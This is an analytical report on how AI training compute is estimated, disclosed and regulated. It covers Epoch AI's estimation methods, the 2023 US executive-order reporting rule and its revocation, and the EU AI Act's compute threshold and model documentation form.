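Much of the information about training runs is missing from the database. According to *Records*, Epoch AI's guide to the database's fields, it gives training compute for 1,429 models (38%), training time for 558 and utilisation for only 63. The database has a field for the power draw of the training hardware, which Epoch calculates from the number and type of chips, but none for energy or emissions.

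The record does include information that Meta published alongside its emissions. In an example in its guide, Epoch estimates the training compute of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 from Meta's figure of 1,720,320 GPU-hours. Assuming 40% utilisation, Epoch gets 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Parameters and tokens alone give 8.4 × 10^23, so in this case the GPU-hours were a useful check on a figure that Epoch could have calculated without them.

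Training compute is harder to establish for the largest models. In a list from mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models that it believed had used at least 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold. Only the entry for Inflection-2 cites a figure taken directly from the developer, although Meta had also published the total for Llama 3.1, which Epoch calculated from the model's design. For eight of the 33, Epoch gave no number, only its reasons for thinking they had passed the threshold. It could not rule out that another 22 models had also passed it.

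| Basis | Example | Epoch's estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own figure | Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Parameters and training data | Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Chips and training time | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Spending | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| Benchmark scores | GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Quality of output and the company's resources | Veo 2, a video model | Over 10^25, no figure |

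Epoch estimates compute from spending by dividing the cost of a run by the price of computing. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which Epoch converted to between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. For Mistral Large, Epoch used a known training cost and a French cloud company's prices to get 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so a modest error in the price would move the model below the threshold.

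### Working backwards from test scores

When a developer reveals neither the design nor the hardware, Epoch can infer compute from the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. It collects scores for models whose compute is known and fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. It then uses each curve to find the compute expected to produce the new model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks.

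Epoch tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

The method will overestimate the compute of any model trained more efficiently than those used to fit the curves. Epoch tries to limit this by fitting only models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, and it declined to apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro because it was released later than the others. It also excludes reasoning models, whose scores depend partly on how long they work on each answer. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), complains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of his company's training compute have typically been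 too high. A bias of this kind may be one reason for his complaint.

One of the main purposes of the record is to let researchers compare compute with performance, to find out how much progress comes from scale and how much from better algorithms. That comparison is circular if the compute figure was itself inferred from performance. Epoch AI tells users to leave such estimates out of these analyses, which excludes many of the leading commercial models.

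Epoch grades each record by its least certain figure. The grades are 90% intervals, so about one true value in ten should fall outside them:

- **Confident** means within a factor of 3. A developer's statement that it used 30,000 H100 chips for 45 days would qualify.
- **Likely** means within a factor of 10. The evidence might be a detailed leak, or an engineer's remark on a podcast.
- **Speculative** means within a factor of about 31, and covers best guesses, such as those based on models with similar abilities.

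Epoch's methods page gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because its hardware and training time are known only from second-hand reports. An error of up to 31-fold in either direction would put GPT-4's training compute anywhere from 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The top of that range is more than 900 times the bottom, compared with an 88-fold gap between the two carbon estimates for Google's architecture search. The range is too wide to show which side of a legal threshold GPT-4 falls on. For a model near 10^25 FLOP, even a confident estimate can't show this.

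### "Please Report Your Compute"

In 2023, Epoch's researchers asked developers to make this guesswork unnecessary. *Please Report Your Compute*, an opinion piece in the computer-science magazine *Communications of the ACM*, noted that none of the prize-winning papers at three major AI conferences in 2021 had clearly stated how much compute they used. It gave six reasons for doing so:

- Other researchers would know what they needed to reproduce an experiment.
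- Comparisons between models would show whether an improvement came from better algorithms or more compute.
- The public would learn which organisations could afford to train the largest models.
- Researchers could study more precisely how performance depends on scale.
- They could then forecast when new abilities, and new risks, might appear.
- Regulators could require special reviews for models above a certain amount of training compute.

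None of these reasons concerns energy, carbon or the climate. The piece presents its request as an extension of other transparency norms, such as publishing code and model cards. Its 18 references include none of the carbon studies. Some of the references discuss energy, including "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known critique of large language models, but the piece cites that paper only for the point that language models can be too big.

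The two groups of researchers also wanted different figures. Strubell and colleagues had asked for training time and hardware, and NeurIPS had built similar questions into its checklist. "Please Report Your Compute" calls hardware and time alone "not an acceptable substitute" for FLOP, and criticizes NeurIPS in a footnote for usually accepting them. *Green AI* had asked for FLOP four years earlier, but with tuning experiments included. Epoch's researchers recommended counting only the final training run. They agreed that including experiments would be more rigorous, but thought it would be harder.

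Authors who wanted to comply had few good tools for measuring compute. Energy trackers had been available for several years, but Epoch's team found that software for counting operations sometimes overcounted or undercounted. The team suggested that the developers of PyTorch and similar programming tools build in a reliable counter. Until then, authors could estimate their FLOP with an online calculator.

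### The appeal of December 2026

More than three years later, the leading companies were publishing less. In *AI leaders say they want transparency*, published on 7 December 2026, Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler called for companies to be required to publish the training compute of their models. All three work at Our World in Data, a research group that publishes statistics on global problems. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both said that September that the public needed to know about the technology, and the three writers proposed training compute as an easy place to start.

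The article argues that forecasting AI progress depends on knowing what has driven it. If progress has come mainly from more compute, shortages of chips, electricity and data centres could slow it down. If it has come mainly from what the article calls know-how, it faces fewer physical limits, and governments may have little time to react. Outsiders can't tell which is the case without knowing how much compute went into the latest models.

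Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* republishes Epoch's figures and colours each one by its origin. It counts a figure as reported if the developer's own number was at least one of Epoch's sources. Even by this generous definition, most of the figures are estimates. Ritchie (2026) added in a summary for her newsletter, *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, that half of the models have no figure at all. On a separate timeline of the leading models, she and her colleagues found no figures reported by developers, and hardly any outside estimates for models from the past year.

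Ritchie argued that companies could publish the numbers the same day, since they already need them for reports to regulators. One of her readers, Kevin Lacker, replied that companies report FLOP differently, so the published figures would be inconsistent. He also objected that an operation on an older chip is not worth the same as one on the newest machines.

The second objection matters less than the first because a chip's speed does not change the number of operations. It has some merit only where newer chips use less precise numbers.

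Inconsistent counting is a problem. That week, for example, after Kaplan gave an upper limit for the training compute of most of Anthropic's 2026 models, a colleague had to clarify on social media that the figure included reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which a model learns from feedback on its answers. A user of the forum LessWrong recorded the exchange in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

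Inconsistent accounting would make published figures useless only if the discrepancies were large. Counting a multiplication and an addition as one operation changes the total by a factor of two, which is small compared with Epoch's 31-fold margin for speculative estimates. Including research and failed runs can make a much larger difference. At Kyutai, the whole Moshi project took more than 25 times as many GPU-hours as its final training runs, so a company that published a total without saying what it covered could leave readers almost as uncertain as before. A sentence stating what the total includes would solve most of this problem.

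Laws that use compute thresholds have the same problem, with more at stake. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that thresholds are practical only if regulators set clear rules for counting compute. It calls for rules that are hard to game and don't discourage companies from using compute to make models safer.

### Which research the governance papers used

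A compute threshold makes sense only if more training compute tends to produce a more capable, and possibly more dangerous, model. The evidence for this came from research on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with compute. Both the 2022 trend study and "Please Report Your Compute" rely on that research. The earlier carbon studies were not designed to show this link.

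Sevilla and colleagues trace their line of research back to "AI and Compute". Their section on related work covers earlier estimates of compute growth, the cost of continuing it and the size of models, but no carbon estimates. They cite neither *Green AI* nor the papers by Henderson's and Patterson's teams.

The people involved also connect the study to AI governance. Lennart Heim, a co-author, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and did part of the research on a fellowship at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The acknowledgments thank Hernandez, who co-wrote OpenAI's post, and several AI governance researchers. Heim later wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) with Leonie Koessler, on how regulators could use compute as a first filter for deciding which models need closer attention. The paper discusses several alternatives to raw FLOP, including risk estimates, tests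 of a model's abilities, and compute adjusted for better algorithms, but neither energy nor emissions has its own heading among them.

Another policy paper, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), extrapolates directly from the trend data to help regulators judge how many models their rules will cover. It forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will have passed 10^26. Epoch AI has made similar projections and presents them as relevant to regulation.

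Energy accounting could have influenced compute reporting even where it wasn't cited, because by 2022 machine-learning researchers were already familiar with the request to publish hardware and training hours. The Foundation Model Transparency Index did cite Henderson's and Strubell's teams when it asked companies for their training compute, and Epoch used Meta's GPU-hours. But the clearest borrowing was from compute tracking to energy accounting. *Green AI* opened with OpenAI's chart, Google's researchers needed OpenAI's FLOP count to estimate GPT-3's emissions, and Morand and colleagues converted FLOP into energy for 93 systems.

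CSET, a security-policy centre at Georgetown University, is unusual in arguing for compute reporting on both environmental and governance grounds. It describes compute as a business resource, a large consumer of energy and a rough proxy for a model's capabilities, and calls on standards bodies to agree on one way to account for it. It contrasts the lack of such a standard with the established rules for financial and carbon accounting. Companies could use the same records to manage their budgets, measure environmental impact and decide when a larger model needs more safeguards. CSET argues that environmental impact has been hard to measure partly because compute has no standard accounting method, and it does not base its proposal on existing carbon reports.

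## The US federal reporting rule of 2023 to 2025

The US government began regulating AI by training compute on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order used training compute to decide which AI developers had to report to the federal government, although there was no agreed way to count it.

### What the order required

Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two reporting duties. One applied to companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models", which are broadly trained models whose abilities could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. These companies had to report:

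- current and planned training, and how they protected it from physical and cyber threats;
- who owned and held the model's weights (its learned parameters), and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and any steps the company had taken to meet safety objectives.

The other duty applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. They had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

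Neither list includes energy or emissions. Based on Meta's figures for its largest Llama 3.1 model, a run of 10^26 FLOP would have taken about 81 million GPU-hours and used 57 GWh at the chips' rated power, so the amounts were large enough to ask about. The order did not explicitly require companies to report a model's training compute either. A company had to estimate its compute to know whether it was covered, but could then answer every listed item without giving the figure. However, the first item was broad enough for the Commerce Department to request that figure.

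Until the department set its own criteria, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, such as DNA. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At 30–50% utilisation, a cluster at that threshold would take 23 to 39 days to perform the 10^26 operations that made a model reportable. The cluster would need roughly 101,000 NVIDIA H100 chips at their 16-bit speed, or half as many at their 8-bit speed, and the order did not specify which speed to use.

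Section 4.2 also directed the department to propose rules for American cloud companies under a separate law on economic emergencies. The companies would have to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could be used for cyberattacks. This came closer to verification than the other duties, because the information would come from the cloud company rather than the developer. But it covered only foreign customers, and a report had to include only the customer's identity and the existence of the run.

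### Where 10^26 came from

The order gives no reason for choosing 10^26. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* called the threshold arbitrary and noted that it was several times the 2 × 10^25 operations reportedly needed to train GPT-4. A senior official told reporters that, to the official's knowledge, the threshold "will not catch any system currently on the market" and was meant for the next generation of models. CIO Dive, which reported the remark, mistakenly gave the threshold as 10^26 operations per second, a million times the order's threshold for computing clusters. Officials most likely chose a round number above the training compute of the largest model they knew of.

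Developers took longer to reach the general threshold of 10^26 FLOP than the official's remark might suggest. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* used estimates of 5 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest model of 2023 and 3.8 × 10^25 for the largest of 2024. It counted only about two publicly available models above 10^26 in April 2025, three months after the order was revoked. On these estimates, no model released while the order was in force exceeded the threshold. Companies may still have had to report, because the duty also covered planned training and unreleased models.

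The idea of compulsory reports has a clearer history than the number. In April 2023, Matheny, the president of the research organisation RAND, urged the Senate Armed Services Committee to have companies report large clusters, training runs and trained models under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial support for national defence. Six months later, the order used the same law to require much the same reports. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz, who strongly opposed the order, cited Politico's reporting that RAND staff supplied substantial drafts and were especially involved in section 4. According to the same letter, a RAND spokesperson said the organisation had provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

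Matheny had earlier founded CSET and then hired Ben Buchanan from it while working in the Biden White House, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Buchanan later explained the reporting duty to the press as a White House adviser, saying that the government wanted to know AI systems were safe before companies released them, according to Mintz's *Biden's AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones* (2024). The people who can be linked to the rule thus came from security policy, and none of them justified it by the environmental impact of training.

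### The survey of January 2024

Companies filed reports before the Commerce Department had written a permanent rule. On 26 January 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, issued a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing or planning dual-use foundation models. A law firm's note from the same day, Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), still described the administration as preparing to use the Defense Production Act. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that developers of the most powerful systems now had to report.

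The bureau confirmed in September that it had collected responses, but did not give the number of companies or any of their answers. Under its survey rules, every response is confidential unless a senior official decides that secrecy would harm national defence. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any company reported a run above 10^26 operations, or how it counted them. The survey may have informed officials, but it added nothing to public records such as Epoch AI's database.

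### The proposal for quarterly reports

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), officials called the January exercise a pilot and announced a regular system to follow it. The full proposal appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. It kept the main threshold but changed several other conditions:

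| Condition | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | Over 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster's maximum speed | 10^20 operations per second | Over 10^20, without the technique that skips zeros |
| Cluster's network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
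| Cluster's location | A single data centre | No such condition |

Each quarter, a company would email the bureau if it had carried out a run above the threshold, had acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would have to cover plans up to 15 October. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would have 14 days to complete an inadequate response and seven to answer requests for clarification. After its last reportable activity, the company would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

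The questions would cover the order's three subjects, plus anything else about a model's safety and reliability or risks to national security, but again not energy. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year answering. For 15 companies, that would be about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

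The proposal noted that the model threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" and cited Epoch AI's tracking of large models as evidence, which directly links the public record of training compute to a federal rule. The other three footnotes cite defence and technology companies on military and security uses of AI, and none cites the carbon literature.

The rule would have added the new duties to the Bureau of Industry and Security's existing rules for industrial surveys, which already carried penalties. If a company refused to answer, the bureau could issue a subpoena and the government could ask a federal court to enforce it. Anyone who wilfully failed to comply faced a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would matter little to a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on a training run, but the threat of prison might deter it. The survey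 rules set no specific penalty for an honest miscount.

### A threshold without a counting method

The proposal's only explicit counting rule was that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. This resolved a twofold difference between competing conventions but left larger questions open.

The order's threshold applied to a model, while the proposal's applied to a training run. If a company used 8 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain a model and another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the model's total of 1.2 × 10^26 would exceed the order's threshold. It would exceed the proposal's threshold only if the two stages counted as one run. The proposal defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and gave pretraining and later fine-tuning as examples, but did not specify whether to add their compute together.

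The proposal also did not explain how to treat failed runs, repeated calculations or the compute used to generate synthetic data. The whole Olmo 3 project used 5.6 times as many GPU-hours as its final run. If the same ratio applied to compute, a project with a final run of only 2 × 10^25 FLOP would use 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in total. Casper and colleagues warn that a narrow count encourages developers to move work into exempt activities. The European Commission later wrote much fuller counting rules.

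The bureau would return incomplete answers, but the proposal included no routine procedure for checking whether complete answers were true. In a typical bureau survey, a company official certifies that the information is correct to the best of his or her knowledge. The Defense Production Act did allow the bureau to inspect records and premises and to take sworn testimony. If the bureau had chosen to use that power and had staff who understood training logs, an inspector with access to a company's logs could have tested a FLOP figure much more thoroughly than any outside researcher.

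The cluster reports would have helped only a little. A cluster at the threshold, running for a year at 40% utilisation, would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. That is enough for twelve training runs of 10^26 operations, but the owner could instead have used it all for small experiments and serving customers. The bureau would have needed records of compute allocation to tell which. In many cases, the developer itself would also have filed the cluster report.

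Some supporters of the proposal wanted more sources of information. IAPS, an AI policy institute, asked in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* for a voluntary way for individual employees and third parties to report to the bureau. Companies would not have controlled this evidence, though a tip from an engineer is less precise than a log. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, wanted companies to report unforeseen behaviour by their systems within a week of discovering it. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to any use of compute thresholds as the trigger for reporting, writing on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank.

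### The argument over the Defense Production Act

Much of the opposition concerned the law behind the rule. At a budget hearing in June 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte told Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that Congress had meant the Act for securing supplies in wartime. She replied with other examples of the Act's use, such as semiconductors, according to *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), an account by the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which opposed the rule. In October, the foundation (2024) asked the bureau to withdraw the proposal, arguing that it misused the Act, burdened developers and put their confidential business information at risk.

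Critics also objected that the President had bypassed Congress. At a U.S. House hearing, one member argued that Congress had wisely not authorised the administration to regulate AI differently from other technologies, and that the order used emergency powers to do so anyway. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, criticised the legal basis of section 4.2. It contrasted the Act's purpose of national defence with the order's much wider concerns, including algorithmic discrimination and job losses.

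The bureau answered in its proposal that AI was already part of military equipment, signals intelligence and cybersecurity. It argued that to rely on the most capable models, the government had to know who was building them, how reliable they were and how well companies protected them from attack. The Act expressly allows the government to collect information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. SIIA (2024), a trade association with nearly 400 members in the information business, accepted that the bureau's expertise in national security was an important reason to give it the task. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, had listed the Act among existing powers that the White House could use to deal with AI.

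The objection that the bureau was using a wartime power seems weak for a survey, because the bureau regularly used this power to study industries in peacetime and the AI rule did not force anyone to produce or sell anything. The objection that the rule was really safety regulation is harder to dismiss. The bureau proposed that active developers report indefinitely, and it wanted the results of tests such as whether a model could copy itself. The White House had also publicly presented the reporting duty as a way to obtain safety test results, and had said little about military supply. A one-off study of the AI industry would have been easier to defend legally than a permanent reporting system, but it would soon have gone out of date.

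### Revocation and the export rule

Using an existing law let the administration start collecting reports within three months, but it also made the policy easy to undo. According to Cruz's letter, a RAND paper had warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn the order and had advised Congress to consider more permanent legislation. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, through Executive Order 14148 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). The bureau had not completed its rule, which the AGORA database of AI laws lists only as a proposal (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). The revocation removed the order's thresholds and its instruction to collect reports, but did not repeal the bureau's general survey rules.

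A second federal rule, the AI Diffusion Framework, also used the figure of 10^26. The Biden administration issued it in one of its last acts, restricting exports of advanced chips and of the weights of some AI models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* explains that the framework used 10^26 FLOP to identify "controlled models" and aimed to keep the United States and its allies ahead in AI. A miscount would have mattered more under this framework than under the reporting rule, because it could determine whether a company was free to send a model abroad. Casper and colleagues, writing after the framework appeared, still found no standard method for deciding which activities to count.

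The Trump administration rescinded the framework later in 2025, although Anthropic had urged it to keep the export controls. So neither federal use of 10^26 lasted, but some state laws adopted the number.

In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models before release. As Frazier explains in the legal publication Lawfare, developers can ask whether a model qualifies as a "covered frontier model", and the threshold comes from classified benchmark tests led by the National Security Agency.

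## The European Union's AI Act

The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP lost its legal force in January 2025. In August 2025, the European Union began to apply a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The EU's AI Act also requires many developers to record the energy they use for training, so it covers both the energy figures that climate researchers had asked for and the compute figures that compute trackers had asked for.

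These rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. They apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU under its own name, wherever the company is based. The Act calls such a company a provider. The European Commission enforces the rules through its AI Office.

### Who has to report

The Act sets no minimum size for a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. GPT-3, trained with 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, would have qualified. A model that only transcribes speech would not, even at 10^24 FLOP, because it can do just one kind of task. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

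Article 51 creates a more strictly regulated class of models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold, and it can change the threshold without a new law. Providers of these models have to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

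Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once a model crosses the threshold, or once the provider knows that it will. Companies reserve chips well before a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before training starts and track it afterwards. The notification should give the FLOP count to two significant figures and explain how the provider calculated it.

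A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, for example because it performs far worse than the leading models in tests. The provider must supply the evidence, and it must meet the stricter duties while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept the argument that safety measures have made a model harmless. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative and fine the provider.

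Article 53 also applies to smaller general-purpose models. Together with Annex XI, it requires providers to keep technical documentation that includes training compute, training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk. The Act therefore probably would not have required the Allen Institute for AI to record energy use for Olmo 3, whose training run has one of the fullest public accounts.

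All these duties have applied since 2 August 2025. For models already on the market before that date, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Where the two requirements came from

The energy requirement came from the European Parliament. The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models, and Parliament voted to add some in June 2023. Its text would have required developers to use available standards to reduce energy consumption and to build models whose energy use could be measured and logged. Developers would also have had to register their models with details of computing power and training time, but the text set no FLOP threshold.

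The threshold emerged that autumn, when Parliament, the Commission and the national governments negotiated the final law. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models. Spain, which then chaired the governments' side, looked for a compromise that would put the heaviest duties only on the most powerful models. To identify those models, the negotiators agreed in December on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

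The energy requirement thus appeared in a draft several months before the compute threshold, but the threshold does not seem to derive from it. The Act treats compute as a sign of what a model can do. For the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, the European Commission cites a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, part of the research on compute and performance. No amount of energy use triggers further duties under the Act.

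Voluntary disclosure had a small influence on the guidelines. The Commission based its lower figure of 10^23 FLOP on eight models with roughly a billion parameters. For two of them, it took the GPU-hours from the model card, where companies such as Meta list them beside emissions. One was an image generator that took 200,000 hours on A100 chips. The Commission assumed a utilisation of 50% and got about 10^23 FLOP. At 30%, the same hours would give 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP, below the figure the example was meant to support.

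The Commission first considered a lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP in its consultation paper, according to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a comparison of the drafts by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the threshold after deciding that several of the models it had used as examples, which universities and non-profit groups had trained for research, did not represent those it wanted to regulate.

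### The Model Documentation Form

In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, part of the code, turns Annex XI into specific fields. Their precision depends on who receives the answers:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | Calendar days and chip-days, to one significant figure | A range, such as one to three months |
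| Training compute | FLOP, to two significant figures | Order of magnitude |
| Energy used for training | Megawatt-hours, to two significant figures | The same |
| Compute for a sample task after training | FLOP, to two significant figures | The same |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range, such as 100 to 500 billion |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure |

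Companies also have to describe how they measured or estimated compute and energy. They provide this information only on request. The AI Office must specify which items it wants, state its legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what it strictly needs. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office, and both must keep the answers confidential. Businesses that build products on the model receive its size range but no compute or energy figures.

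The public sees neither figure. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* covers the one document that every provider must publish, a summary of the training data. The Act also tells the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. Inclusion would suggest that a model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, though the Commission can also list models trained with less. The Act does not give other scientists the figures that Strubell's team and Google's researchers had wanted them to be able to read.

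By August 2025, the signatories of the code of practice included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which does not contain the form. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta refused to sign. Meta has nevertheless published GPU-hours more regularly than most of the signatories. Companies that don't sign still have to keep the records in Annex XI. The European Commission expects them to explain how they comply by other means and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

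### What the AI Office could check

In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) argues that a government can compare a run's expected compute, duration, dataset and capabilities, since scaling laws imply that they should be consistent with one another. If they aren't, officials know what to ask about. The AI Office could make similar comparisons using the form.

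The design method would work well for a conventional model. Meta trained Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Even after rounding, these figures give a total within a few per cent of the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta reported. For a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3, the AI Office would also need the number of active parameters. The form has a field only for the total number, so the estimate of DeepSeek-V3's training compute would be eighteen times too high.

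The hardware check is much weaker because the form rounds chip-days to one significant figure. Llama 3.1 took 1.29 million chip-days, which a company would enter as 1 million. That entry could mean anything from 0.95 to 1.5 million, so the utilisation implied by Meta's FLOP count could range from 30% to 47%. Nearly any utilisation in the range Epoch AI considers typical for large runs would pass. The AI Office could ask for the exact hours, but a company that invented a consistent set of figures would still pass both checks.

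National authorities receive training compute only to the nearest power of ten, presumably to protect trade secrets, but they receive energy use to two significant figures. Since a known amount of energy can narrow training compute to a sixfold range, authorities can learn more about compute from the energy figure than from the compute figure.

### Energy without a common method

The energy field is less precise than its two significant figures suggest, because it doesn't specify whether to include cooling, processors or idle machines. DeepSeek could have entered either the lowest estimate for DeepSeek-V3, 1.07 GWh, or the highest, 3.9 GWh, as long as it explained its method.

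If a company doesn't know its energy use, the form lets it estimate the figure from computing resources. The AI Office learns little from such an estimate that it could not have worked out from the chip-days. If the company lacks essential information from its cloud or hardware supplier, it can enter "N/A" and say what is missing. A developer that rents its chips may therefore have no energy figure, even though the data centre has an electricity meter.

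The form also has no field for emissions, water use, the location of the data centre or the source of its electricity, so an official would have to request more information to convert the energy figure into carbon emissions. Belfield, whose main concern is preparing governments for powerful models, proposes that companies disclose the location and primary energy source of their computing clusters before a run, partly so that others can estimate emissions. In this respect, his proposal would be more useful to a climate researcher than the EU's form.

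The Act allows the Commission to adopt binding rules on how to measure both compute and energy. Until such rules exist, companies are to describe their own method on the form. The Commission does not appear to have adopted any rules by December 2026. The guidelines cover compute but not energy, so the AI Office would have to compare energy figures that companies had calculated in different ways.

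### What counts as training compute

The Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including both pretraining and fine-tuning. It treats everything the provider does to a model after the main pretraining run starts, including updates after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A model released at 8 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore cross the threshold if its provider later used another 3 × 10^24 FLOP to improve it. The American proposal of 2024 had left open whether to add such stages together.

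The compute used to generate synthetic data also counts, if the data are not publicly accessible. When a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100. The total can be large, even though generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about 2 FLOP per parameter. If a company used a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B to generate 10 trillion tokens and kept one trillion, generating them all would take 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP, most of the way to the threshold.

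The Commission leaves out:

- safety tests and other evaluations;
- research whose only contribution is what people learn from it, such as failed experiments;
- the training of a larger "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns from;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning;
- calculations that chips repeat to save memory.

Most of the development work counted in the carbon accounts of Olmo 3 and Moshi would probably be exempt as research. A company could use five or twenty-five times as much computing as its final runs used and correctly report only a fraction of it to the AI Office.

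The guidelines also define "training compute" in two ways. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it covers only operations that directly contribute to changing the model's parameters. To check whether a model meets the systemic-risk threshold, providers have to use the wider total. A company that adjusted its model's parameters with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and spent 2 × 10^24 FLOP on private synthetic data would have to notify the Commission, though it would be below the threshold under the narrower definition.

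### A model near the threshold

Near the threshold, the 30% error that the Commission permits can decide the outcome, whichever method a provider uses. Suppose a company copied the design of DeepSeek-V3, with its 37 billion active parameters, but trained the model on 40.5 trillion tokens. The short formula gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (40.5 × 10^12) ≈ 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is under the threshold. With the DeepSeek engineers' figure of 250 billion FLOP per token, which includes attention, the total is

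(250 × 10^9) × (40.5 × 10^12) ≈ 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is over it. The difference is well inside the permitted error, since a reported 9.0 × 10^24 would cover a true total as high as 1.17 × 10^25.

A company planning the run could not use the hardware method to tell in advance whether the total would pass 10^25 FLOP. At DeepSeek's speed, the run would take about 7.3 million GPU-hours. The total would pass 10^25 FLOP if the chips achieved more than 38.5% of their maximum 16-bit speed, and the company could reasonably expect either 35% or 40%.

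With the lower estimate, the company would only have to meet the ordinary duties, and if its licence were open enough, it would not need the compute and energy records. It would have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model for systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft if it used the higher estimate. The estimate for any model with a true total between 7 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP could fall above or below the threshold without its provider breaking the 30% rule.

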